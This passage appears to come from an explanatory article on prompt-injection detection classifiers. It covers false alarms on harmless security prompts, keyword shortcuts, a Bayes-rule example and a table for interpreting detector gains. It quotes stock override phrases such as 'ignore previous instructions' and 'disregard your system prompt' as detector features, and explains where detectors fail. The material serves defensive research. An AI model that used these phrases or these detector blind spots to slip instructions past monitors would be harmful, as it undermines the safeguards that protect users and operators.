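| DistilBERT, written for the benchmark | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

On the public prompts, DeBERTa didn't improve, and DistilBERT's improvement could be chance. A developer who tested only on the first set would conclude that the problem was solved. Increasing the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no clear difference. Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from the public collections, which might work better.

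Changing the threshold didn't help enough either. When F1 was kept at 0.95 or higher, DeBERTa's lowest average false-alarm rate on the public prompts was 22.6%. DeBERTa made many of the errors with high confidence. In one training run, it gave about a third of all the harmless security prompts an injection probability of at least 0.9.

Other detectors had different trade-offs. ProtectAIv2 flagged only 8.3% of the public prompts but 41.0% of those written for the benchmark. PromptGuard 2 flagged 10.2% of the public prompts and 22.3% of those written for the benchmark, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test data.

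A classifier can also rely on phrases in which no single word is suspicious. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 24.7% of the others. Measuring keyword mass could miss this kind of shortcut entirely.

Shire and Kim's word-level evidence comes only from a linear model, which gives each word or pair of words a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Its strongest signs of an injection included "tool", "disregard" and "system". It assigned an injection probability of 0.717 to a request to explain why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase. Unlike a transformer, a linear model can't use the rest of the sentence to reinterpret a word. Shire and Kim say the transformers' errors are consistent with similar word associations, but they didn't test this inside the models.

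### When a keyword is good evidence

Keywords are often legitimate evidence of an attack, so removing a classifier's reliance on them can make it miss more attacks. When Li and Liu applied a general method for removing shortcuts to their detector, accuracy on harmless prompts with trigger words rose from 64.3% to 86.7%, but accuracy on attacks fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

How much a word proves depends on where the text comes from. Suppose 1% of the prompts to a chatbot are attacks, and "ignore previous instructions" appears in 20% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless prompts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt with this phrase is an attack are

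$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.20}{0.001} \approx 2.0,$$

or a probability of about 67%. At a company that teaches people about prompt injection, the phrase might appear in 10% of harmless prompts. The odds then fall to about 0.02, or a probability of 2%. A classifier that gives the phrase the same weight in both places will be wrong in at least one of them.

A simple keyword detector in *PIDS-Bench* shows the same thing with real data. It caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test data, but everything it flagged there was an attack. The same rules wrongly flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts.

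A classifier uses a keyword as a shortcut when it responds to the word the same way even after the context changes the word's meaning. Replacing "kill" with a control word should lower the logit a lot in a threat and very little in a sentence about a computer process. If the drop is 3.0 in the threat and 0.3 in the harmless sentence, the classifier is using the keyword as evidence. If the drop is 3.0 in both, it is probably using a shortcut.

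This test assumes that the text contains enough context to settle the meaning. If the whole text is the word "kill", a high score may be reasonable. The correct output also depends on the platform's rules. If a children's game bans a swear word in every context, flagging it every time is correct, not a shortcut.

### Combining attention, influence and behavior

The following table is for classifiers whose robust accuracy on the training attack rose above that of both the control and the noise arm. The behavior column is the best place to start because it shows whether the classifier has improved. The other two columns help explain why.

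| Attention | Influence | Behavior | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More on keywords | Keywords matter more in harmful texts but not in harmless ones | Catches more harm with and without keywords, with no more false alarms | Better use of keywords. Exchanging attention between the classifiers can test whether attention caused the gain |
| More on keywords | Keywords matter more in harmful and harmless texts | More false alarms on keywords, more harm missed without them | Reliance on trigger words |
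| More on keywords | Keywords matter as much as before, distractors less | As good or better on all four kinds of text | Real gain, but the extra attention on keywords may be a side effect |
| No consistent change | Distractors matter less | As good or better on all four kinds of text | Real gain without the shift in attention that the popular account predicts |
| Any change | All words matter less | Resists synonyms but misses edits that change the correct label | Lower sensitivity to words in general |
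| Any change | Signs of the training attack matter more | Improves only on attacks similar to those in training | Recognition of an attack style, which Redwood's researchers suspected in their own classifier |
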